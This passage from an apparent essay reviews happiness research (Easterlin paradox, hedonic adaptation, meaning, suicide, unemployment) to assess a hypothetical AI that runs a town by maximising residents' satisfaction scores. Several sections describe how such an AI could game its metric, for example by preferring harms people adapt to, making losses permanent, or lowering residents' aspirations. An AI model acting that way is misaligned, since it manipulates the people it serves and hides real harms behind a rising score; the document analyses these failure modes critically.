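Stevenson and Wolfers also found no income at which satisfaction stops rising. When they split countries into a poorer and a richer half, a given percentage increase in income went with a somewhat larger gain in satisfaction in the richer half. They report that satisfaction usually rises over time as countries' economies grow, though the United States is an exception. The share of Americans who are "not too happy" has increased since the early 1990s. Stevenson suggests this is partly because most income gains went to people who were already well off, and partly because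 Americans became more isolated. Their average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020.

O'Connor replies that critics often mistake short-run movements for long-run trends. He also points out that if each doubling of income brought the same gain in satisfaction over time, satisfaction should have risen a lot in poor countries that grew quickly. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet its average satisfaction fell. India also grew fast while its satisfaction stagnated. These examples are suggestive, but by his own argument a few countries aren't enough to settle the question.

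The two sides are partly answering different questions. Stevenson claims that more income raises satisfaction if everything else stays the same, while Easterlin's claim is about growth as it actually happened, including whatever came with it. Both could be true if growth tends to bring side effects that people dislike. Easterlin's question is more useful for the town, because residents experience the AI's side effects as well as its improvements.

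### Estimates from 2026

*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) uses more than 1.5 million Gallup interviews from 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Respondents placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Among otherwise similar people, those with twice the income placed themselves about 0.3 points higher on average. Countries with twice the income per person averaged about 0.5 points higher.

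They then followed countries over time. The table shows their estimates before they added controls for population and social conditions, converted into the gain from doubling a country's income. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Country group | Countries | Gain from doubling income | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 106 | 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.57 |
| Low income | 24 | 0.62 | 0.18 to 1.05 |
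| Lower-middle income | 30 | 1.30 | 0.26 to 2.34 |
| Upper-middle income | 24 | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.46 |
| High income | 28 | 0.84 | −0.23 to 1.91 |

Economic growth was associated with higher wellbeing worldwide, contrary to the Easterlin paradox, but the result for rich countries was not statistically significant. Oparina and colleagues interpret this as support for the paradox in rich countries. But the range for those countries includes both no effect and an effect several times the size of the one for upper-middle-income countries, so these data can't show that growth has stopped helping rich countries.

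The estimate for rich countries falls to about 0.2 points once the analysis controls for health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. If growth pays for better hospitals, which make people happier, then controlling for health removes part of growth's effect. But the control is appropriate if good government causes both growth and health. The Gallup data aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

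O'Connor's main objection applies here too. Eleven years may not cover a full business cycle, and year-to-year comparisons pick up recessions and recoveries. Oparina and colleagues include unemployment in some versions of their analysis to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that the period is short. They also note that the upper-middle-income group contains eight of the 13 countries that Easterlin excluded because their data showed only a recovery.

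### Whether money stops helping the well-off

A separate dispute concerns differences between individuals at a single time, so it can't show what economic growth does. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. The data came from 33,391 employed American adults, who were prompted on their phones several times a day to report how they felt.

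Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found a levelling-off only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly changed. They suggest that money doesn't relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

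Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts even this limited version. The reanalysis took the threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it, and its method allowed happiness to jump at that point. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a straight line fitted about as well for the unhappy group.

Kahneman and Deaton saw a plateau for everyone because their questions had a ceiling. They asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and high earners averaged 89 per cent of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the answers couldn't separate the fairly happy from the very happy. An AI maximising that score would have treated high earners as having little left to gain, although a finer scale showed that their happiness still differed a great deal.

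Income also explains little of how people feel. Its correlation with average happiness was 0.09, and the typical person in a household earning $250,000 was about five points happier on a 100-point scale than one in a household earning $15,000. Differences in life satisfaction are larger. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), a later study by Killingsworth found that people worth millions or billions of dollars rated their satisfaction between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000.

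Killingsworth says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* that the link between income and satisfaction is evidence against the worry that people aren't pursuing what makes them happy. But satisfied people may also be better at making money, so studies of lottery winners test the effect of money more directly.

### Meaning and national income

The Gallup World Poll has also asked people whether they feel their life has an important purpose or meaning. Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, compared the answers across 132 countries. Life satisfaction was substantially higher in wealthy countries, but meaning was higher in poor ones. Ranking countries by satisfaction would therefore put the rich ones near the top and would not show that more of their people felt their lives lacked a purpose.

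Religion explains much of the difference. People in poor countries were more religious, and Stevenson notes that the link between income and meaning disappeared once the analysis accounted for this. Wealth may weaken religion and, through it, people's sense of purpose, or religious countries may happen to be poorer for other reasons. The yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how much meaning someone finds in life, and a devout person may say yes partly because their faith teaches that every life has a purpose.

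The Global Flourishing Study, which asks a wider set of questions, is following more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory for five years. Its first results appeared in 2025. In *The things that money can't buy* (Laine Perfas, 2026), the study's co-author Tyler VanderWeele says that in every round so far, people in richer countries have rated their lives more highly and felt more financially secure, but people in middle-income countries have reported better relationships, more meaning and a stronger concern for others.

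Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland scored highest on overall flourishing, while Japan and Turkey scored lowest. VanderWeele thinks the leading countries share strong community life and fairly high attendance at religious services, though he calls some of this speculation. The ranking depends on how the parts of the overall score are weighted. A score based only on life evaluation and finances would favour richer countries.

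Interviewing 200,000 people measures each country precisely but gives only 23 countries to compare. With so few, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. A handful of unusual countries can also create or hide a pattern, and people in different countries may use the same scale differently.

The evidence on boredom is more reassuring. Stevenson finds little relationship between a country's income and whether its people said they felt bored, felt proud of something they had done or did something interesting the day before. This suggests that prosperity by itself does not make life dull, at least at the incomes countries have reached so far.

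### When countries and individuals show opposite patterns

Within a country, satisfaction and meaning usually go together. Oishi says in Psychologie Aktuell's *Residents of poorer nations find greater meaning in life* that Americans who are highly satisfied with life also tend to find it meaningful. VanderWeele reports that financially secure individuals find more meaning in life, but that people in richer countries find less on average.

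These findings are compatible. For example, the poorer half of people in a poor, religious country might rate the meaning in their lives at 8.2 on average and the richer half at 8.6, while the figures in a rich, secular country might be 7.0 and 7.4. Richer people report more meaning in both countries, yet the rich country's average is 1.2 points lower. Raising someone's pay in either country needn't reduce their sense of meaning, but ending most shared religious life might reduce it for everyone.

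Surveys in Japan show something similar within one rich country. The government there began collecting data in 2024 on *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living. People with higher incomes reported more of it, but income was more closely linked to life satisfaction than to *ikigai*. Stevenson reports that people with a strong sense of *ikigai* were much more likely to volunteer and take part in their communities.

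The town's AI improves individual lives, for example by finding a man a better flat. Going by the pattern within countries, that should if anything add to his sense of meaning. But the AI also replaces the meetings and committees through which residents dealt with one another, which might lower meaning across the whole town. Comparing rich and poor countries isn't enough to predict which effect would be larger. It does show that a whole society can score high on satisfaction and comparatively low on meaning, so satisfaction scores can't be used to measure both.

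These survey results suggest that the AI's objective could detect a loss of freedom. After accounting for income, health, social support and several other conditions, Oparina and colleagues found that countries where an extra 10 per cent of people were satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives scored about 0.13 points higher on the ladder. If the relationship were causal and held in the town, a fall in that share from 90 to 40 per cent would lower the score by more than 0.6 points, so the AI would have a strong reason to avoid it.

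The Global Flourishing Study supports this, since feeling free to pursue what matters had a positive effect worldwide, with the largest effect in more developed countries. But both surveys measure how free people feel, so they would not detect the loss of a choice that a parent no longer wants.

### Suicide in happy places

Suicide rates can help check survey answers because they don't depend on how people use a rating scale. Wealthier countries, where people reported less meaning in life, also had higher suicide rates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*. But poor countries often record deaths less completely, and some religious societies have strong reasons not to record a death as suicide.

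Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. In *Dark Contrasts* (2011), Daly, Oswald and colleagues found that American states with higher life satisfaction tended to have higher suicide rates. Utah ranked first for satisfaction and had the ninth-highest suicide rate, while New York ranked 45th and had the lowest. The pattern remained after they adjusted for population differences such as age, income and employment, and it also appeared across Western industrialised countries.

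They suggest that being unhappy may hurt more when everyone else seems happy. If so, an AI that raised most people's satisfaction could make life harder for the few it failed to help. But nobody has shown that this is the cause. Gun ownership also affects how often suicide attempts are fatal, and it is far lower in New York than in most mountain states.

The pattern again reverses for individuals. In *Life Satisfaction and Suicide*, Koivumaa-Honkanen and colleagues (2001) followed Finnish adults for 20 years and found that those who were dissatisfied at the start were markedly more likely to die by suicide. Low satisfaction is therefore a warning sign for an individual, even if high average satisfaction is a poor guide to a place's suicide risk.

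Averages can't reveal such deaths. At a rate of 12 per 100,000, fairly typical of rich countries, the town would expect two or three suicides a year among its 20,000 adults. If someone who had answered 0 died, the average of the remaining answers would rise very slightly. The suicide rate would not be a useful warning sign for a single town either. Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce five or more suicides in about one year in ten. A doubling of the rate could therefore go unnoticed in the town for many years, though it would be noticed within a year in a country of 50 million people.

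### Falling satisfaction among the young

Satisfaction surveys have clearly detected one recent decline. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* found that life ratings fell sharply over the past decade among people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but rose on average among young people in the rest of the world. The gap between generations was already wide in the 2024 edition, in which Americans aged 60 and over ranked 10th in the world for happiness and those under 30 ranked 62nd.

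These young people live in rich countries and still report that their lives have got worse. They haven't fully adapted to whatever went wrong, which counts against the idea that people in comfortable societies will call themselves satisfied whatever happens.

An AI that maximised the national average could overlook a decline among young adults. If a fifth of adults are young and their ratings fall by one point, a quarter-point gain among everyone else cancels the loss. Publishing the score by age would reveal the problem, but the AI would have no reason to act on it unless helping the young was the most efficient way to raise the average.

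### Durkheim on booms and crashes

Durkheim concluded that booms bring on anomie just as crashes do. In Vienna, suicides rose from 141 in 1872 to 216 in 1874, during a financial crisis. In Italy, where wages and trade grew after unification, they rose by 36 per cent between 1871 and 1877. He rejected poverty as the explanation because suicide should then fall when people prosper, and because poor regions such as Calabria had very few suicides.

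Prosperity and suicide both rose in Italy, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, because suicide rates were rising across much of Europe in those decades. Easterlin's followers warn about this problem. A better test is whether suicide rises more than usual in prosperous years.

Luo, Florence and colleagues (2011) found in *Impact of Business Cycles on US Suicide Rates, 1928–2007* that the overall suicide rate generally rose in recessions and fell in expansions. The largest rise came in the Great Depression, from 18.0 per 100,000 people in 1928 to 22.1 in 1932. The pattern held for each age group between 25 and 64 but not for people aged 15 to 24 or those over 75. Stuckler, Basu and colleagues (2009) found in *The public health effect of economic crises* that in Europe each one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with a 0.8 per cent rise in suicides among people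 under 65.

Durkheim was therefore right that suicide rises in crashes, but apparently wrong that it rises in ordinary booms. His defenders can reply that an ordinary boom is too gentle to count as the abrupt transition he had in mind. That reply is harder to make about China, which had one of the fastest rises in living standards in history. Wang, Chan and Yip (2014) report in *Suicide rates in China from 2002 to 2011* that the country's suicide rate fell during this period by more than half from its level in the late 1990s. Part of the fall is probably due to people moving to cities, where they had less access to pesticides, but Durkheim predicted that suicide would rise.

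Other cases fit his theory better. VanderWeele speculates that Japan and Turkey do badly in the Global Flourishing Study because they industrialised so quickly that people abandoned the traditions that had given life cohesion and meaning. This explanation is close to Durkheim's, but VanderWeele proposed it after seeing the results. Poland also changed very quickly after 1989, yet it is in the study's top five.

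These results are also hard to apply to AI because past booms brought both prosperity and jobs, and the jobs may be what protected people from suicide. If so, the data can't show what would happen if AI made everyone richer while reducing the need for their work. In past booms, the benefits of employment may have outweighed any harm from sudden prosperity, and so hidden it.

### What surveys can show about anomie

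Social comparison and anomie both involve rising standards, but they should affect satisfaction differently. If people's standards rise as fast as their incomes, satisfaction stays flat, as Easterlin found in rich countries. Under anomie, wants rise faster than incomes, so satisfaction should fall. Between 1981 and 2019, satisfaction rose slightly, on average, in the developed countries while their incomes doubled. That is hard to reconcile with widespread anomie, unless a change in how people used the scale hid a decline. The United States since the 1990s and young people in the English-speaking countries are better candidates for anomie, because their satisfaction did fall.

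A fall in satisfaction could have many causes other than anomie, including loneliness, debt and expensive housing. To identify anomie, a survey would need to ask about norms. It could ask people how much income or success they would need to feel they had enough, and whether they think others would agree. If the levels people named rose faster than their circumstances improved, and agreement weakened at the same time, that would be much stronger evidence of anomie than a low score for meaning.

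Most national surveys interview a new sample each time, so they can show that a country's average has stayed level, but not whether people adjusted to a change, they never minded it, or some suffered from it while others gained. To distinguish these cases, a survey would have to interview the same people repeatedly.

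## Panel studies of adaptation to good and bad events

In a panel study, researchers interview the same people year after year, so they can see whether someone's satisfaction recovers after a loss. Many psychologists once expected that it nearly always would. They thought each person had a usual level of happiness, called a set point, that depended mostly on genes and personality, and that events moved people away from it only temporarily. If that were true, nothing the town's AI did for residents or took from them would change their satisfaction scores for long.

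### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known early evidence is a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The winners got less pleasure than the comparison group from everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

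The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others, although later writers often cited the study as proof that neither fortune nor disaster matters much. The result for the winners is weak because the groups were small. A comparison of two groups of 22 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.84 standard deviations, or about 1.7 points on a typical life satisfaction scale. The lottery could therefore have made people a good deal happier without the study showing it.

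Replication Index (2026) objects that the theory can't explain lasting happiness, such as that of couples who have lived together contentedly for 50 years. A defender could reply that these people had high set points all along. Testing that reply requires people's scores from before the event. Panel studies have these scores, but Brickman and his co-authors interviewed everyone only once, after the event.

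### Which events people get over

The psychologist Richard Lucas used German and British panels to follow people who developed a long-term disability. The German panel included 679 such people, interviewed for about seven years before the disability began and seven years after. The British panel included 272, with shorter records. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, or roughly 0.8 to 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, and recovered little in the following years.

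In *Does Happiness Adapt*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) found more recovery. They estimated that disabled people regain about 30 to 50 per cent of the wellbeing they lose, depending on how severe the disability is, though they call their calculations illustrative. Even with 50 per cent recovery, half the loss would still show in the wellbeing score.

An average recovery of 50 per cent could mean that everyone regained half of what they lost, or that half the people regained all of it and the rest regained nothing. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) suggests that recovery varies between people. Among 307 people who became disabled, those who had been moderately agreeable beforehand were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied four years later than those who had been moderately disagreeable.

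People seem to adapt more completely to some other events. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags And Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used twenty years of German data and found that unemployed men adapted little. They could not rule out full adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off. This doesn't prove that people adapted fully to those five events, because random variation in the data could hide a small lasting loss. Satisfaction also often began to change before the event, so a comparison that starts the year before a divorce may use an already unhappy year as the person's normal level.

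By 2006 Ed Diener, Lucas and Christie Scollon had concluded that the set-point theory needed revising. Most people's usual level of happiness is above neutral, differs from person to person, and can change permanently. They also argued that pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move separately.

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) tested the lottery result again with a far larger sample. They surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The draw is random, so the prizes probably caused any lasting difference. The winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

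An Australian panel study of 18 life events by Nathan Kettlewell and colleagues (2020) found a similar split. Good events stopped improving people's feelings within two years, but a large financial gain continued to raise their life satisfaction. Separation, serious illness or injury, and large financial losses lowered both feelings and life satisfaction, and neither recovered.

On this evidence, life satisfaction is a better objective than the set-point theory implied, because disability, unemployment and sudden wealth change it for years. Money also changes life satisfaction for longer than it changes affect, so an AI maximising affect would have less reason to make people richer.

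An objective based on wellbeing scores treats some serious losses as temporary, because a widow's score can return to its earlier level even though her husband is still gone. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, point out that grief may persist as brief, intense moments that hardly affect a person's average mood and that even surveys taken at random times of day are likely to miss.

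If people adapt to a permanent loss, an AI that adds up their scores over many years counts it as a temporary one. The mother's rating fell from 9 to 7 when she lost her say over her daughter's school. If it climbs back steadily over two years, her total loss is equivalent to 2 points for one year. A change that permanently raised her score by a quarter of a point would make up for that in eight years. If she never adapted, she would lose 2 points every year and the change would never be worth making. The AI therefore has a reason to prefer harms that people get used to.

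### Contented patients who would give up years of life

In a colostomy, surgeons redirect the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, and the patient wears a bag to collect waste. Loewenstein and Ubel describe colostomy patients whose moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. The researchers asked the patients how much time they would give up, if they had ten years to live, to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, or 15 per cent of their remaining lives. In earlier research on dialysis, many patients were willing to give up more than half of their remaining lives.

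Suppose forty of the town's residents have colostomies that surgeons could reverse, and each would give up 18 months of life for the operation, or 60 years in total. If their satisfaction has already recovered, reversing the colostomies would add nothing to the town's satisfaction score, and an AI that maximised the score would send the surgeons elsewhere.

To test whether patients were overstating their satisfaction, Loewenstein and Ubel's team telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from the clinic that treated them. They told the others only that university researchers were surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same high satisfaction, even though the first group was evidently thinking more about the disease.

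Scale norming, in which people change what they mean by a rating, is a more serious possibility. In one study, dialysis patients and healthy people spent a week carrying devices that prompted them at random times to report their mood. The two groups' reports differed only slightly. Reporting mood in the moment removes errors of memory, but the patients could still have changed their idea of a good mood.

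A better test checked whether patients used the rating scale differently from healthy people. Patients with diabetes or emphysema, and people without either disease, rated 26 other circumstances from 0 to 100, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. The patients rated life with their own disease higher than healthy people did, but they didn't rate the other circumstances higher, as we would expect if illness had made them more generous with their ratings. They also ranked their disease as less severe relative to the other circumstances than healthy people did, and a change of scale wouldn't alter a ranking.

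Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that the recovery is mostly real, but the test covered only two diseases, not colostomies, and the same team found that older people do mean something different by "perfect health". Still, scale norming seems unlikely to explain most of the patients' contentment.

### Mistake or missing good

If colostomy patients really feel well, their willingness to give up 18 months of life to have the colostomy reversed needs explaining. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, consider whether choices like this are mistakes. People underestimate how far they will adapt, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, such as bowel function when they are asked about it. If the patients would be no happier after the operation, a hedonist should advise them to keep the colostomy and the 18 months.

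In a 2008 lecture, Kahneman argued that when healthy people say how many years they would give up to avoid blindness, their answers measure fear. Fear explains patients' answers less well, since they already live with the condition, but they could still be wrong about how much better life would be without it.

Loewenstein and Ubel tried to correct the mistake. They had people recall good and bad events from their own past and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in a randomised experiment covering four health conditions, the exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life people would give up to avoid the condition, or on what risk of death they would accept. Participants seem to have learned that they would be fairly happy with a disability, but still wanted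 to avoid it. A stronger exercise might have changed more people's choices.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies*, surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, yet they valued life with one much lower than current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one. The researchers suspect that the former patients had forgotten what it was like and answered from a general belief that it must have been bad.

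Health planners must therefore decide whose valuation of a condition to use. The book chapter *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* addresses this problem. For the town, the choice affects only the size of the loss. Even current patients, who rate the condition most favourably, would give up 15 per cent of their remaining lives to reverse it, although it hardly shows in their mood.

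Loewenstein and Ubel think the patients want a wider range of things they can do, rather than a better mood. Illness narrows that range, and people care about it even after they have adjusted to a smaller one. This is close to Sen's idea of capabilities, and would also explain why a person might value a choice she rarely makes.

Another cited study bears more directly on agency. It described patients spending their last 30 days in intensive care and asked people how much healthy life they would give up to improve that month. The improvements included more control over daily surroundings and a part in treatment decisions. Three quarters would give up some time for at least one improvement, and the median amount they would trade for a single improvement was more than seven months.

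That is a lot of time to give up for one better month, and the exact figure is doubtful. People would give up 7.2 to 7.7 months for one improvement but only 8.3 for all four together, so many may have been saying that a good death matters without weighing the amounts. Among those willing to trade any time at all, the medians rose more sensibly, from about 10 or 11 months for one improvement to 24 for all four. Answers like these can show that people value control beyond how it makes them feel, but they are a poor guide to how much happiness an AI should give up to preserve it.

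### Adapting by losing hope

Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, followed patients for six months after a colostomy or a similar operation on the small intestine. The operation was potentially reversible for 41 patients and permanent for 30. Reversibility depends mainly on anatomy, so the two groups should have been fairly similar in temperament. Patients rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about their satisfaction, and placed their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10.

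| Patients | Satisfaction, one week | Satisfaction, six months | Ladder, one week | Ladder, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Possibly reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The patients with the better prospects ended up 1.6 points lower on the ladder. Symptoms troubled both groups about equally, so the difference probably came from what they expected. Someone who hopes to recover may see no point in getting used to the bag, or may keep comparing today with life after the next operation.

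Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the beginning and the end of the study. The researchers also left out patients' scores once their operation had been reversed, so the reversible group at six months included only people still waiting for a reversal, some of whom may have been unhappy because of the delay. The result needs repeating with more patients before anyone relies on its size.

If the effect is real, the town's AI could raise its score by making losses permanent, or by convincing people they are. Suppose, when the town averaged 7.4, a fifth of residents hoped to win back some decision the system had taken over. If giving up hope raised each of their scores by 1.3 points, as it may have for the permanent patients, the town's average would rise by 0.26. Announcing that school choice would never return would take almost no effort. Keeping a way for residents to regain these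 decisions would protect them if the system failed, but it would lower the score.

### A model of habituation and comparison

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, ask why people get used to good things and why people compare what they have with what they want. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Their agents search a grid for food and get a reward of 1 for each step they spend on the food, 0 on an empty square and −1 on poison.

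The agents learn from a second reward, which can have three parts:

*f* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − *ρ*).

Here *r* is the actual reward, *Q* is the reward the agent has learned to expect from that action, and *ρ* is an aspiration level the designer chooses. The weights *w* set how much each part counts. The middle part produces habituation, because *Q* rises as the agent gets used to the food, so the same meal then adds less to *f*. The last part compares the reward with the aspiration level. Dubey and colleagues treat *f* as the agent's happiness, and they acknowledge that this is very simple.

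Comparison makes agents less happy at first but better at finding food. With an aspiration level of 0.9, each empty square counts as a loss of 0.9, so the agent soon moves somewhere new. On a small grid, the best agent that used only comparison collected an average of 2,097 units of food reward in 2,500 steps, while the best agent that used only actual reward collected 1,322.

Habituation helps when the world changes, because agents that get used to a good thing leave it more easily once it stops being good. In a version where the food moved every 1,250 steps, agents that used only the actual reward valued the old location so highly that they stayed there long after the food had gone. They collected 840 units in 5,000 steps, while agents with both habituation and comparison collected 2,846.

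The same formula shows how an optimiser could exploit aspirations, for example when *w*₃ is 1, the other weights are zero, and someone else is trying to raise the agent's happiness.

| Share of time on food | Aspiration level | Average happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0% | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

An agent that never eats but has a negative aspiration level is as happy as one that always eats and has high aspirations. Dubey and colleagues note that an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be "deluded", because empty squares would please it and it would most likely never find the food. A system told to maximise the agent's happiness, *f*, would not need to provide any food if it could change the agent's aspiration level, *ρ*.

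People are harder to change than agents on a grid, and nobody has shown that a public service could lower a whole town's aspirations this far. But if the town's AI tried different ways of presenting its decisions and kept those followed by higher scores, it would tend to favour the ones that led residents to expect less.

High aspirations aren't always useful either. When food was scarce, agents that relied on comparison alone could become so pessimistic that they began to avoid the food. In another task, where agents chose repeatedly among ten almost equally good options, those that used comparison did no better than those that didn't, and were unhappier throughout.

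### When adaptation is a benefit and when it is concealment

That last result suggests that an AI should welcome adaptation when nothing better is available, because discontent then has no use and a person is better off without it. If a man who can't walk again comes to enjoy his life, he has really benefited, and an AI that helped him find new things to enjoy would deserve the credit. Adaptation also matters when deciding which conditions to treat first, because a disability that people adapt to causes less suffering than one they don't adapt to.

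Adaptation hides a harm when a recovered well-being score is treated as evidence that the loss didn't matter. An AI would make that error if it refused to reverse a colostomy because the patient was cheerful, or if it removed parents' say over schools because they would get over it. In both cases a better option is available, but the discontent that signalled it fades.

Loewenstein and Ubel suggest distinguishing the two by telling a random group of citizens what life under different conditions feels like, including how well people adapt, and then letting them discuss which conditions to prevent and how much to spend on preventing them. If informed people would still pay a lot to avoid a loss, an objective that counts the loss as having no long-run effect on welfare is missing something. The town could ask the same question of people who had already lost control of a decision, if it was willing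 to give that control back.

The method works for colostomies because the patients still want what they lost. A parent who no longer wants a say over schools would offer nothing to get it back, and her answer wouldn't show whether she had found something better or had an adaptive preference. Her earlier scores would help a little. A fall from 9 to 7 in the first year shows that the loss once mattered to her, and the AI could be required to count that fall in full unless it could show that she recovered because of something new in her life, not because it had encouraged her to expect less. This comparison isn't possible for her granddaughter, who grew up without a say over schools and so has no score from before the loss.

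## Evidence from people who live without paid work

If machines met everyone's needs, most people could live without a job, and some people already do. Unemployed people want work and can't find it, most retirees have given it up by choice, and some married people live on a partner's income. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed research on all of these groups. They also covered lottery winners, who could often afford to stop working, and citizens of the Gulf states, where governments long provided comfortable jobs. They selected the studies by judgement, so their review doesn't cover all the evidence.

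None of these groups lives in a society where work has become unnecessary, but comparing them can separate factors that usually occur together. For example, an unemployed man of 62 and a retired man of 62 may spend their days similarly, but people expect only the first to have a job.

### Ordinary days in an unsatisfying life

Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time workers and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg for *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*. Each person divided the previous day into activities and, for each activity, rated how strongly they had felt four good feelings, such as happiness, and four bad ones, such as stress. Net affect is the average rating of the good feelings minus the average rating of the bad ones, with longer activities counting for more.

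| Measure | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Satisfaction during the day's activities (0–10) | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Net affect | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Share of waking time when the strongest feeling was a bad one | 15% | 17% |

The two groups' days felt equally good because two differences cancelled out. Unemployed people felt worse than workers while doing the same things, such as eating or watching television, which lowered their net affect by 0.45. But workers spent almost six hours of an average day at work, where their net affect was lower than in any other activity. The unemployed spent that time on things people enjoy more, such as seeing friends, which raised their net affect by 0.46. On Sundays, when few people work, workers felt better than the unemployed.

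With samples of this size, the true gap in satisfaction during the day could be as large as half a point, but that is still only about a fifth of the gap in life satisfaction. Unemployment may not explain all of that gap, since the unemployed had less than a third of the workers' household income and were much less likely to have a degree. However, the German panel data also showed that unemployed men's satisfaction stays low. Hoang and Knabe's *Time use, unemployment, and well-being* found, using British data from 2014 and 2015, that unemployed people enjoyed their days more than workers did but were substantially less satisfied with their lives.

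An AI that maximised affect would therefore have little reason to prevent mass unemployment, while one that maximised life satisfaction would have a strong reason to. A hedonist might think the first AI was right. Knabe and colleagues think unemployed people get used to their new routine but still regard a job as part of a good life. These people don't lower their standards to fit their circumstances, so their life satisfaction reflects the loss.

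### Deaths after plant closures

Ill people are more likely to lose their jobs, which makes it hard to tell whether unemployment damages health. Plant closures largely avoid this problem because healthy and ill workers lose their jobs together. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) used Danish records to compare 33,070 men whose workplaces closed with similar men whose workplaces stayed open. The table shows how many more of the men whose workplaces closed died, split by whether local unemployment was above or below 9 per cent.

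| Period after job loss | All areas | High local unemployment | Low local unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | +84% | +152% | +36% |
| First 4 years | +36% | +58% | +19% |
| First 10 years | +17% | +24% | +12% |
| First 20 years | +10% | +12% | +10% |

Chan and colleagues give slightly different figures from a later version of the study, 79 per cent for the first year and 11 per cent at twenty years. The long-run figures in the table count all deaths since the closure, including those in the bad early years. Between the sixteenth and twentieth years alone, the death rate was about 7 per cent higher.

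Among 10,000 such men, job loss would cause about 36 extra deaths in four years and 111 in twenty. The risk of dying from circulatory disease rose most clearly, and deaths from suicide and alcohol also rose in the first few years. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan, 2009) found that annual death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 per cent higher in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. Browning and Heinesen suggest that the effect is smaller in Denmark because workers there lose less income and have better public support.

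Most of the Danish men found new jobs immediately, though their earnings were still 8.5 per cent lower ten years later. The study therefore measures the harm of losing a job rather than of living without one. In the town, if 1,000 such men lost their jobs, three or four more than usual would die within four years. The AI would have a reason to avoid the layoffs because the men's satisfaction would fall, but its objective would not include the deaths.

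### What a job provides besides pay

The psychologist Marie Jahoda thought unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose five benefits of work besides pay: structure to the day, contact with people outside the family, status and identity, regular activity, and a part in some shared purpose. She called these benefits latent, because people get them without anyone intending it, and called pay the manifest benefit. Her critic David Fryer argued that the main cause of their suffering is lost income, because people who are short of money can't plan their future or act on their plans.

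If Jahoda is right, people in a society without work could have a generous income and still suffer unless something else supplied the latent benefits. On Fryer's account, a generous income might prevent most of the harm if people could rely on it and use it as they chose.

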